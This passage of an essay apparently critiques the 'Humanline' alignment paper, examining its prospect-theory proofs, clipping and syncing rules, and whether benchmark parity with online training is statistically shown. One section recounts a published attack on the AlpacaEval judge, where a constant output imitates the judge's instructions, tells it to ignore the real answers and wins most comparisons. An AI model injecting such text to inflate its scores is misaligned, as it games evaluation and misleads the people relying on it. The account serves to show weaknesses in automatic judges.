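| Rejecting some tokens reproduces the perceived distribution | Proved, using approximations (Proposition 4.1) |
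| Clipping is a special case of a more general rejection rule | Proved, in a limit (Theorem 4.3) |
| Syncing and clipping let offline data match online data | Tested, not derived |

### Surprisal in place of money

In a gamble, the outcome is an amount of money. In *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) replace that amount with surprisal, the log-ratio of policy to reference probability. They expect training to raise the log-ratio for desirable outputs and lower it for undesirable ones. They support this choice with the derivation behind DPO, which relates the log-ratio to the reward. That relationship holds only for a perfectly trained policy, so treating the log-ratio as what a person gains is an assumption until training has finished.

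Ethayarajh and colleagues then define a class of "human-aware" training losses. Multiplying the log-ratio by a scaling factor gives an implied reward. Subtracting a reference point, the average implied reward over some chosen set of outputs, gives a gain or a loss. A function $v$ turns this difference into a subjective value, and the training loss must be linear in that value. The function must never decrease and must be concave for gains, so that each further gain of the same size adds no more value than the one before. They prove that DPO and PPO's clipped objective both belong to the class.

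DPO's formula makes it more sensitive to losses than to gains, as people are, but nobody fitted the degree of sensitivity to people. The reference point is the implied reward of the losing answer, and the value function is $v(u) = \log\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's. A gain of 1 raises $v$ by 0.38, and a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.62, which is 1.6 times as much. For gains and losses of 3, the ratio is 3.7. In Tversky and Kahneman's function, it is 2.25 for gains and losses of any size.

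A loss can qualify as human-aware without being loss-averse, so the label is weaker evidence of a human bias than it sounds. For example, the straight line $v(u) = u$ never decreases and counts as concave, so a loss built on it would be human-aware even though it values every gain and loss at its actual size. By default, KTO gives gains and losses equal weight. Liu and colleagues ran KTO with a weight of 1.1 on desirable outputs and 1 on undesirable ones, so losses counted slightly less than gains.

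Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether human-aware losses work better than other losses. They compared two human-aware methods, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two methods that are not human-aware. One of those marks each training example as good or bad, and the other combines a margin between good and bad answers with ordinary language modelling. The human-aware methods did better, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The four methods differ in much more than their value functions, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that human-aware losses cannot be called categorically better.

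They left out the weighting function because people do not see a language model's full probability distribution. They also expected the value function for text to be "almost certainly different" from the one for money. Liu and colleagues interpret the omission as an assumption that people perceive a model's probabilities accurately, and ask what follows if people do not.

### How closely the samples must match perception

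Proposition 3.4 concerns two distributions over the possible outcomes of a prompt. One is $\omega$, the weights people give the outcomes, and the other is $Q$, the distribution that supplies the training samples. Utility under either is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight or probability. The proof bounds the difference in two steps:

$$\Big|\sum_y (\omega_y - Q_y)\,v_y\Big| \;\le\; V\sum_y |\omega_y - Q_y| \;\le\; V\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}.$$

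Here $V$ is the largest absolute value any outcome can have. The first step replaces every value with this maximum. The second is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far apart two distributions can be, given their divergence $\text{KL}(\omega\|Q) = \sum_y \omega_y \log(\omega_y/Q_y)$. To keep the error in utility below a tolerance $\delta$, it is therefore enough that

$$\text{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q) \le \frac{\delta^2}{2V^2}.$$

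With values bounded by 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the divergence must be at most 0.005 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Suppose people perceive two outcomes, worth 1 and −1, as equally likely, but the training samples contain them in a 55 to 45 ratio. The divergence is 0.005 and the error in utility is exactly 0.1, so the bound is about as tight as possible. A tolerance of 0.01 would require a divergence a hundred times smaller.

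If the condition holds for every policy under comparison, the policy that looks best on the training samples has a human utility within $2\delta$ of the true best. Matching perception could therefore matter for training as well as measurement.

The proof requires the value function to have a maximum. Liu and colleagues write that prospect theory's value function has one, but the power function they use grows without limit, so they also need a limit on the outcomes. KTO's value function satisfies the condition because it levels off in both directions, while DPO's has no lower limit.

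The weights must also form a probability distribution, but they generally don't add up to 1 for gambles with both gains and losses. In the earlier gamble with a 20% chance of loss, they added up to 0.87. If $Q$ has the same proportions as those weights but adds up to 1, the divergence formula gives −0.12, which has no real square root. Dividing the weights by their total makes the inequality valid again. But that total changes when training shifts probability between gains and losses, so the normalized quantity can rank two policies differently than prospect theory does.

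Finally, $Q$ must give some probability to every outcome that people think possible, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. (The proof reverses this condition, requiring people to think possible everything that $Q$ can produce.) In the instruction-following experiments, Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which never draws the least likely tokens. If someone gave any weight to outputs containing those tokens, the divergence would be infinite, and the proposition would still be true but would guarantee nothing.

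A smaller divergence also doesn't always mean a smaller error in utility. For example, three outcomes might be worth 0, 0.5 and 1 and have perceived weights of 20%, 60% and 20%. Samples in the proportions 25%, 60% and 15% have a divergence of 0.013 and understate the utility by 0.05. Samples in the proportions 40%, 20% and 40% have a divergence about 30 times as large but give the correct utility, because the errors in the proportions cancel out.

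### The case for online samples

Liu and colleagues prove Proposition 3.4, which applies to any source of samples. In the conference abstract, they write that they prove online sampling better approximates the distribution people perceive, but they base their comparison of online with offline sources on a drawing of cumulative curves and on reasoning about two cases.

The assumption here is that people's impressions derive from the current policy. The perceived distribution is therefore a distorted version of the policy's distribution, and online samples roughly follow it. Desirable answers from a worse model tend to have lower surprisal, so their cumulative curve levels off too early, while those from a better model have higher surprisal, so their curve levels off too late. Both kinds of offline data can therefore be further from the perceived distribution than online data.

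They can also lie closer. Suppose a prompt has two desirable answers, and the policy gives the better one 10% of the time. With γ = 0.61, people act as if it appeared 18.6% of the time. Both answers are gains, so the weights sum to one and Proposition 3.4 applies.

| Source of the samples | Share of the better answer | Divergence from perception | Error the proposition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse model | 5% | 0.119 | 0.49 |
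| The policy itself (online) | 10% | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| Slightly better model | 18% | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Much better model | 50% | 0.212 | 0.65 |

Online samples are closer to human perception than samples from the worse model or the much better one, as Liu and colleagues argue. But they miss the 0.005 threshold by a wide margin, and samples from the slightly better model come far closer. The overweighting explains this, because if people exaggerate how often a model does very well, samples from a model that does very well more often will match their impression. So no theorem could show that online samples are always closer. A theorem could cover narrower cases, but it would have to state how much the offline source may differ from the policy.

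The sampling temperature in the experiments further complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues list a temperature of 0.7 for both instruction-following and mathematics. This raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and rescales, which makes likely tokens likelier. Their approximation of human perception raises probabilities to the power γ, which has the opposite effect. With two possible tokens at 90% and 10%, the temperature lowers the rarer one to 4%, while a γ of 0.61 raises it to 21%. By that approximation, samples drawn at this temperature resemble human perception less than unmodified samples from the policy would.

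### From a weighting curve to a rule for rejecting tokens

Nobody can sample directly from what people perceive, so Liu and colleagues turn to rejection sampling. This technique draws drafts from an available distribution and discards some of them, so that the rest follow a different one. Under Proposition 4.1, a token is rejected when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} < M'B, \qquad B \sim \text{Beta}(\gamma, 1),$$

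with both probabilities conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The constant $M'$ is an upper bound on the ratio, and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that falls below any value $b$ with probability $b^\gamma$. A token whose ratio is $\rho$ therefore passes with probability $(\rho/M')^\gamma$.

The proof simplifies the decision weight of a whole answer. If all better outcomes have almost no combined probability, the answer's weight is $\Omega(p)$, where $p$ is its probability. A long answer has a tiny $p$, which brings the denominator of $\Omega$ close to 1 and leaves $p^\gamma$. This power is a product of one factor per token, so Liu and colleagues conclude that one can accept or reject the tokens one at a time.

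The first simplification removes the effect of rank. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely answers, the weighting function gave the best answer 1.4% of the weight and a middling one about 0.05%. Under the approximation, all of them have the same $p^\gamma$, so after rescaling each has a weight of 0.1%, its true probability. The condition behind the approximation can hold only for outcomes near the top of the ranking. Using $p^\gamma$ for every answer overweights rare answers regardless of their quality.

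Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them also gives a different result when done token by token rather than on whole answers. Suppose an answer begins with A or B with equal probability. A has one continuation, while B has four equally likely ones. Raising the probabilities of the five complete answers to the power 0.61 and rescaling gives the A answer 37%. Doing the same at each token leaves A and B at 50% each. The two methods match before rescaling, but the rescaling at each token depends on the tokens before it.

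The distribution that supplies the drafts matters even more. If the drafts come from the reference model, multiplying its probabilities by the chance of acceptance gives accepted tokens in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\gamma} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\,\pi_\theta^{\,\gamma},$$

and not in proportion to $\pi_\theta^\gamma$, which is the target. A vocabulary of three tokens shows the difference, with γ at 0.61 and $M'$ at 5, the largest of the three ratios.

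| Token | Policy | Reference | Chance of acceptance | Accepted tokens | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 32% | 79.9% | 57.7% |
| B | 25% | 9% | 70% | 17.4% | 30.8% |
| C | 5% | 1% | 100% | 2.8% | 11.5% |

People are expected to overweight the rare token C, and the target more than doubles its share. But among the accepted tokens, C is rarer than under the policy. The rule has moved the reference model's distribution part of the way toward the policy's, which differs from distorting the policy's probabilities.

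In the preprint's proof, Liu and colleagues avoid this by taking their drafts from the reference model "filtered through the lens of human perception". If that means sampling drafts in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\gamma$, the accepted tokens follow the target and the algebra is correct. But the drafts are then already distorted before any are rejected. A model writing an answer samples from its actual probabilities (or a sharper version of them), so an ordinary dataset does not contain such drafts.

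If the policy and the reference model are identical, every ratio is 1 and every token has the same chance of acceptance. Unfiltered drafts then yield the policy's own distribution, whatever the value of γ. Actual training is close to this case because one of the two humanline changes keeps the reference model near the policy.

The proposition gives a reason for one of the paper's caveats, that humanline variants will not work with arbitrary offline data. It assumes that the training data come from the reference model, or something like it, and Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption weakens as the data diverge from that model. Their theory therefore predicts the limitation they found.

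### From rejection to clipping

Liu and colleagues see three practical problems with the rejection rule. The probabilities people perceive might reflect the current policy or the previous one. Replacing individual tokens in a finished answer could make it incoherent. Removing tokens could destabilize losses such as KTO, which depend on the whole answer.

Humanline sampling (Definition 4.2) addresses all three. It rejects a token if the ratio of policy to reference is too low or if the inverse ratio is too low. Each test has its own upper bound, $M_P$ or $M_R$, and its own random number from a Beta distribution. A rejected token stays in the text, but its gradient doesn't contribute to the update. The second parameter of each Beta distribution, which Proposition 4.1 fixed at 1, can take any positive value.

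Adding the second test has an unexpected consequence. Suppose both random numbers come from Beta(γ, 1), the distribution derived from human perception, with the same γ. The chance of passing both tests is

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{M_P}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho\,M_R}\right)^{\gamma} = (M_P M_R)^{-\gamma}.$$

The ratio ρ cancels, so with both bounds at 5 and γ at 0.61, every token has a 14% chance of acceptance, however much its probability has changed. This version of the rule therefore trains on a random selection of tokens. The ratio does matter if the two tests use different values of γ, but prospect theory does not determine which values to choose.

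Theorem 4.3 connects humanline sampling to clipping. Liu and colleagues choose Beta distributions with means of $\varepsilon_P/M_P$ and $1/(\varepsilon_R M_R)$ and let a constant $k$ grow without limit. (This $k$ is unrelated to the update interval below.) For the first test, the parameters are

$$\gamma_P = \frac{k\,\varepsilon_P}{M_P}, \qquad \beta_P = k\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon_P}{M_P}\right).$$

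As $k$ grows, the random number's variance shrinks to zero, so it converges to its mean. The first test then rejects every token with a ratio below $\varepsilon_P$, and the second rejects every token with a ratio above $\varepsilon_R$. Setting these limits to $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ gives the range used in PPO and GRPO. Outside that range, neither the clipped term nor humanline sampling produces any gradient.

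The proof is sound, but taking the limit moves the distribution away from the human-derived case. Proposition 4.1 requires the first parameter to be at most 1 and the second to be exactly 1, but both go to infinity in the limit. When $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.8, $M_P$ is 5 and $k$ is 1,000, the distribution is already Beta(160, 840). If 160 were a weighting constant, people would treat a 90% chance as about one in 19 million.

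The chance that a token contributes to training differs accordingly:

| Ratio of policy to reference | Rule from Proposition 4.1 | Two tests with the same γ | Clipping at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.79 | 32% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.81 | 33% | 14% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 14% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 14% | 0% |

The first two columns of percentages use a γ of 0.61 and bounds of 5. Under the rule from Proposition 4.1, a token that has become three times as likely has about double an unchanged token's chance of counting, but clipping excludes it altogether.

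The link between clipping and the human-derived rule is that both belong to a very flexible family of rules. A Beta distribution can concentrate on any number between 0 and 1, so the same construction can produce almost any acceptance range. With the same bounds, it could produce a rule that trains only on tokens whose probability has fallen by 40% to 50%. That rule would also be a special case of humanline sampling, even though it has no apparent connection to a human bias.

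Clipping also ignores how likely a token is. It treats a token that rises from 0.1% to 0.15% the same as one that rises from 40% to 60%, because both have a ratio of 1.5, whereas probability weighting would treat them differently. There is still a general reason to limit the ratio, since people's impressions might lag behind a changing model and a limit keeps training close to what they have seen. But that reason would apply equally to people who perceive probabilities accurately.

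Liu and colleagues state the conclusion cautiously in places, writing that the leading methods are perceptual losses "to some extent". Their theorem supports the narrower claim that clipping and a rule derived from probability weighting are two settings of one adjustable rule.

### The two changes in a humanline variant

Liu and colleagues make two changes that turn any loss comparing a policy with a reference model into a humanline variant. Methods without a reference model, such as SimPO, cannot have a humanline variant.

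The first change is humanline syncing. Every $k$ steps, the training program copies the policy's weights into the reference model after computing the loss but before updating the policy. When $k$ is 1, the reference model is one update behind the policy. Suppose a token's probability starts at 0.10 and three updates raise it to 0.12, then 0.15, then 0.20. With a fixed reference model, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is 0.20 divided by 0.10, or 2. With syncing at every step, it is 0.20 divided by 0.15, or about 1.33.

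The order of the copy and the policy's update matters. An earlier method by Gorbatovski and colleagues makes the copy after the update, so the two models are identical at that moment. Liu and colleagues tested this method with a copy every 1,024 steps, the interval that worked best for it, and found that it performed much worse than humanline syncing.

Liu and colleagues justify syncing by arguing that the standard for judging a policy changes as the policy does. Chicago Booth compares this to people judging quality against their current expectations instead of a fixed past standard. The idea resembles prospect theory's reference point, but neither Proposition 4.1 nor Theorem 4.3 implies it, and it has nothing to do with misperceived probabilities. Yet they attribute most of the improvement to syncing and call the effect of clipping neutral to positive.

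The second change is humanline clipping, which limits every token's ratio before it enters the loss function. Liu and colleagues use it instead of humanline sampling because it is faster and more stable, has fewer settings and performs at least as well. Their default limits the logarithm of the ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5, so the ratio stays between 0.22 and 4.48. For a three-token answer with log-ratios of 0.4, 2.3 and −0.2, DPO would add these up to get 2.5. The humanline variant reduces the middle value to 1.5, for a total of 1.7, and the middle token receives no gradient.

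This clip is stricter than PPO's in that it also blocks updates that would reverse a large change in a token's probability. Suppose a token in a good answer has fallen from a probability of 0.10 to 0.02, so its ratio of 0.2 is below the lower limit. Standard GRPO would still push the token's probability back up. Humanline GRPO has already replaced the ratio with a constant, so the token gets no push until the next sync brings its ratio closer to 1. With $k$ at 1, the clip affects only tokens whose probability has risen more than 4.5-fold, or fallen by a similar factor, in a single update.

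The default limits let the ratio fall by 78% or rise by 348%, but they are symmetric in logarithms, the scale on which the theory measures outcomes. Chicago Booth describes the limits as uneven, which is true only of the ratio itself, and says they make the model imitate how people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. But the clip does not change a rare output whose ratio is 1.

Neither change uses a quantity measured in people. Liu and colleagues chose the clipping range by training models with five different ranges and comparing them on an instruction-following benchmark. The range −1.5 to 1.5 worked best, though most of the others were within the margin of error of it. They could not have used Theorem 4.3 to derive the range from a measured γ, because its construction takes the limits as given and selects Beta distributions to fit them. They ask whether future work should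 personalize γ, but humanline clipping does not include γ.

They also chose $k$ by its effect on training. Syncing at every step worked best for instruction-following, but it made the rewards collapse in mathematics, so they synced every 12 to 24 steps there. They attribute the instability to the smaller model they used for mathematics, not to any difference in how quickly people's expectations change.

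## What equal benchmark scores show, and what they do not

The case for the two humanline changes rests on how well the trained models perform. Their performance matches that of online training on Liu and colleagues' main measure, but the match weakens or disappears on another measure and with other data.

### The experiments

For instruction-following, Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with KTO, DPO and GRPO. Their offline data came from a version of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts, with answers scored by the reward model ArmoRM. In the online runs, the model being trained generated eight answers to each prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs with almost equal scores, about 18% of the total, and added 22% more prompts to compensate. Online and offline models were therefore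 trained on about the same number of pairs, but the online pairs covered a wider variety of prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. For each prompt, an automatic judge compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The default judge is also GPT-4 Turbo, but they used GPT-4.1, which they considered cheaper and better. The table shows length-controlled win rates, the share of comparisons a model wins, statistically adjusted for the length of its answers.

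| Method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40% | 22.19% | 22.45% |
| DPO | 18.07% | 24.82% | 24.96% |
| GRPO | 15.52% | 25.24% | 25.05% |

For all three methods, the humanline variant did significantly better than ordinary offline training, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Adding the humanline changes to online training raised the scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

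In mathematics, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached an accuracy of 0.593 ± 0.019 on the 500 problems of MATH500, whether it was trained with online GRPO or with the humanline variant, which sampled new answers 64 times less often.

The theory is about a model's utility to people, but no person rated an output in any of these comparisons, so they measure that utility only through substitutes.

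The strength of the online baseline matters too, because a weak one is easier to match. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated recent training methods for mathematics and found that many reported gains shrank against well-tuned baselines. Liu and colleagues kept their instruction-following comparison fair by giving every GRPO variant two answers per prompt, which reduces ArmoRM's scores to better or worse. They acknowledge that this "does not unlock the full potential of GRPO". The humanline variant therefore matched a restricted form of online GRPO, and online GRPO with larger groups might score higher.

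### Length-controlled and raw win rates

A raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model's answer. Automatic judges tend to favour long answers, so a developer can raise this number by making a model wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers. It won 22.9% of the comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

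To correct for this, they fit a regression to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(c + \phi\tanh(\ell) + b_x\big).$$

Here $c$ is the model's quality, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers (in standard deviations), $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge, and $b_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$. Setting $\ell$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, when $b_x = 0$, $c = -1$ and $\phi = 0.8$, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 40% chance of winning, which the correction lowers to 27%. With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

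The humanline results depend heavily on which of the two measures is used. The next table gives raw win rates, then the share of the gap between offline and online training that humanline closed on each measure. The last row is for Gemma2-27B-Instruct, a larger model from Google, trained on answers from the smaller Gemma2-9B-Instruct.

| Model and method | Offline, raw | Humanline, raw | Online, raw | Gap closed, raw | Gap closed, length-controlled |
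|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, KTO | 14.13% | 14.70% | 19.47% | 11% | 95% |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 16.07% | 20.18% | 22.99% | 59% | 98% |
| Llama3-8B, GRPO | 12.61% | 18.11% | 18.82% | 89% | 102% |
| Gemma2-27B, DPO | 45.17% | 61.37% | 74.22% | 56% | 110% |

The contrast between length-controlled and raw win rates is sharpest for the larger model. The humanline version is slightly ahead on length-controlled win rate, at 67.45% against 66.49% for the online version. On raw win rate it is almost 13 points behind, nearly six times the standard error of the difference. The length correction lowers the online model's score by 7.7 points and raises the humanline model's by 6.1, so the regression attributes much of the online model's raw lead to length.

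For KTO, humanline barely changed the raw win rate but made the answers 15% shorter than the offline model's. That is an improvement if the judge overvalues length, but the raw win rate alone doesn't show it.

Dubois and colleagues give a good reason to trust the length-controlled figure. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for raw win rates. But these models differ widely in ability, and a measure that ranks them well can still be wrong about two models a point or two apart. Liu and colleagues also used a different judge, so the correlation may differ for their results.

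The correction treats the effect of length as an error, but some answers are longer because they contain more useful content. When the lengths clearly differed, the human raters AlpacaEval used to validate its judges chose the longer answer 64% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people mostly rejected padding when nothing else varied, so part of that 64% probably reflects better content. Either way, the result is a problem for a theory about human perception, because for the larger model humanline matches online training only after the correction removes a preference that human raters also show.

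### The source of the offline data

In the main experiments, the offline answers came from a separate copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model Liu and colleagues were training. This is a favourable case, because a model is likely to assign high probability to its own answers. When they repeated the offline runs with answers from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rates with humanline were similar, at 22.18% for KTO, 26.26% for DPO and 24.24% for GRPO.

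With these answers, the smaller model's raw win rates also came close to the online ones. Humanline KTO reached 20.30%, above the online figure of 19.47%. DPO was about a percentage point below its online counterpart, and GRPO matched its own. KTO's poor raw score in the main experiment was therefore specific to that dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the evidence for parity is stronger than it was from the first dataset alone.

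The 27-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to the source of its data:

| Training of Gemma2-27B with DPO | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.90% | 35.45% |
| Offline, answers from Llama3-8B | 48.59% | 32.36% |
| Humanline, answers from Llama3-8B | 56.27% | 44.49% |
| Offline, answers from Gemma2-9B | 56.58% | 45.17% |
| Humanline, answers from Gemma2-9B | 67.45% | 61.37% |
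| Online | 66.49% | 74.22% |

With the Llama answers, humanline scored ten points below online training even on the length-controlled measure. It still beat ordinary offline training by 7.7 points, so the design claim holds for both datasets, although humanline matched online training on only one. Switching from Llama's answers to Gemma's without humanline raised the score by 8.0 points, so choosing better data helped about as much as changing the loss.

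Liu and colleagues predict which data will work by computing the average log-probability per token that the reference model assigns to each answer before training. In the least probable quarter of their data, where training worked significantly worse, this average ran from −1.03 to −0.36, or a typical token probability between 36% and 70%. They argue that improbable tokens trigger clipping more often, so the model learns less from each example.

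Improbable answers may also be worse or belong to harder prompts, so sorting answers by probability does not isolate the effect of probability. To separate these causes, a researcher could have a language model paraphrase one set of answers into more and less probable wordings of equal quality, then train a model on each version.

Liu and colleagues' condition of "sufficiently high" likelihood also needs a threshold set in advance. If researchers choose it after seeing the results, they can attribute every failure to unsuitable data, and no result could refute the claim.

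### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two models were equally good. With a small or noisy benchmark, even a large difference may not be surprising. On AlpacaEval, a reasonable estimate of the standard error of the difference between two of the smaller models is 1.9 points. If one model were truly 3 points better, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference about two times in three.

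*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in claims that a compressed model is nearly as good as the original. The paper states a commitment made in advance: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". It instead uses an equivalence test, in which the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

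The margin for treating two scores as equal should be justified. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. For humanline, a natural margin is half the gap between offline and online training, since a method that passed would keep at least half the benefit of online training. For KTO, that is 2.5 points.

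The test also needs standard errors, and Liu and colleagues print none for KTO. The nearest are those for humanline DPO on the same model, which run from 1.31 to 1.36. AlpacaEval defines its standard error as that of the raw win rate, so using it for the length-controlled score is an approximation. Taking 1.36 for both models and treating their errors as independent, the calculation is:

$$22.19 - 22.45 = -0.26, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{1.36^2 + 1.36^2} = 1.92,$$

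$$-0.26 \pm 1.645 \times 1.92 = -3.4 \ \text{to}\ +2.9.$$

The interval extends below −2.5, so the test does not establish equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin the data support, which avoids a dispute over which margin to choose. For this comparison, that margin is 3.4 points. Humanline KTO could be as much as 3.4 points worse than online KTO, which is about two thirds of the benefit of online training, or as much as 2.9 points better.

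A paired comparison would probably narrow the interval. Both models answered the same 805 prompts, so if some prompts are hard for both, comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this approach. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the tightest margin would fall to 2.5 points, at the proposed limit. Liu and colleagues could run this analysis on their existing outputs.

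The three methods together give stronger evidence than KTO alone against a large overall shortfall on this measure. The differences between humanline and online training were all close to zero, at −0.26, −0.14 and +0.19 points, with an average of −0.07. If the errors were independent, the margin of error for that average would be at least about 1.9 points. They are not fully independent, because all three comparisons use the same prompts and judge.

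Other sources of error would widen the margins instead. A standard error calculated over prompts does not include how much a score would change if the model were retrained with a different random seed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If the standard errors here were 40% too small, the narrowest margin for KTO would be 5.5 points, more than the gap between offline and online training.

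In mathematics, the two accuracies are identical to three decimal places, but this is little evidence that the experiment measured them precisely. Liu and colleagues do not define the ±0.019. It is most plausibly a standard error, because the simple formula for 500 right-or-wrong answers at 59.3% accuracy gives 0.022. In that case, the difference between the two accuracies is zero with a standard error of 0.027, and its 90% confidence interval runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, or 22 problems either way. *DeepSeekMath* reports a gain from GRPO of 4.9 points on the related MATH benchmark, only slightly more than 4.4. If ±0.019 is instead a 95% confidence interval, the 90% interval for the difference narrows to ±2.3 points.

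Pairing would narrow the interval here as well, to about ±2.5 points if the two models had the same result on 440 problems and each solved 30 that the other missed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so sampling many answers to each problem and averaging their scores would narrow the interval further. Benchmark size is less of a concern, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and both benchmarks are larger than that.

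### What the scores measure

Two models can have equal win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and still behave differently. One might win mostly on coding questions and the other on personal advice. Online KTO's answers are about a quarter longer than humanline KTO's, a difference users would notice. Equal win rates against a third model also don't rule out a clear winner when the two models' answers are compared directly.

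Automatic judges can also be badly wrong. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested AlpacaEval with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the prompt. Simple texts such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, told the judge to ignore the answers above, and presented a fake task with two empty answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, treated the fake task as the real one and chose whichever empty answer favoured the null model.

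The null model's text had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix found by automated search raised the rate to 86.5%. The best verified entry on the leaderboard at the time had 57.5%. A human judge would have given the null model no wins. The length correction raised its win rate because its text was short.

There is no reason to think Liu and colleagues' models did anything similar, and the attack is not evidence of how GPT-4.1 would respond to it. A milder version of the problem could still affect their results. Online and humanline training both reward whatever ArmoRM scores highly. If ArmoRM and GPT-4.1 both give higher ratings for some feature that readers do not value, both kinds of training would raise the win rate by producing more of that feature. Equal scores would then show that the two methods are equally good at producing text that a reward model rates highly.

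Automatic judges do better in ordinary use than this attack suggests. AlpacaEval reports that an earlier GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator. But always picking the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time, so agreement at this level is weak evidence that a judge recognizes quality. AlpacaEval advises against using its scores for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

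Psychologists call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) stresses that a benchmark score is only a way to estimate the capability users care about. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About half of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered evidence that they measured the intended quality, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

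Bean and colleagues distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from its task and its scoring metric. For *Humanline*, the phenomenon is how useful a model is to people, the task is to answer 805 prompts, and the metric is how often GPT-4.1 prefers the model's answer. MATH500 has a much more reliable metric, since an answer is either right or wrong, but it measures something further from the theory.

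Some benefits of online training may not appear in a win rate. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model whose outputs must follow a strict format. Online GRPO kept every output valid even with no penalty on drift, because the model was penalized as soon as it wrote an invalid one. Offline DPO compares only the two answers in each pair and leaves the probabilities of all other outputs unsupervised. A humanline model trained offline is still never trained on its own mistakes, so a developer who needs strict formats would have to test separately whether its outputs are valid.

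### A useful engineering result

Despite these doubts, humanline training still improves on ordinary offline training. For GRPO, the length-controlled win rate rose by 9.7 points, about five standard errors, and the raw win rate rose by 5.5 points. The gain extends to DPO and to a second family of models. Humanline GRPO takes about twice as long as offline GRPO but less than a sixth as long as online GRPO. Liu and colleagues measured these times over five runs on four H100 graphics processors. They did not let the online method generate and train at the same time; doing so would make it less slow by comparison.

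A developer who already has suitable data can therefore get most of the length-controlled benefit of online training in much less time. Whether a possible three-point shortfall matters depends on the product. A developer can check for it by training one model online and comparing the two on real tasks. In mathematics, the practical gain is that sampling and training no longer have to be synchronized at every step.

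Humanline training appears to have been used outside the original experiments. According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh said that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, recently combined it with online training. The combined version learns from data produced by a slightly older copy of the model, an easier case than the fixed datasets for which Liu and colleagues claim parity.

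## Other explanations for the same results

If imitating human perception makes training work, offline training with the right changes should match online training. Several theories that have nothing to do with perception predict the same match, so observing it cannot show which theory is right, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. Liu and colleagues describe earlier explanations of online training's advantage as complementary to theirs, but this leaves open how much of the gain each one explains. Their ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method at a time, give some indication of each explanation's share.

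### Coverage and the ease of checking

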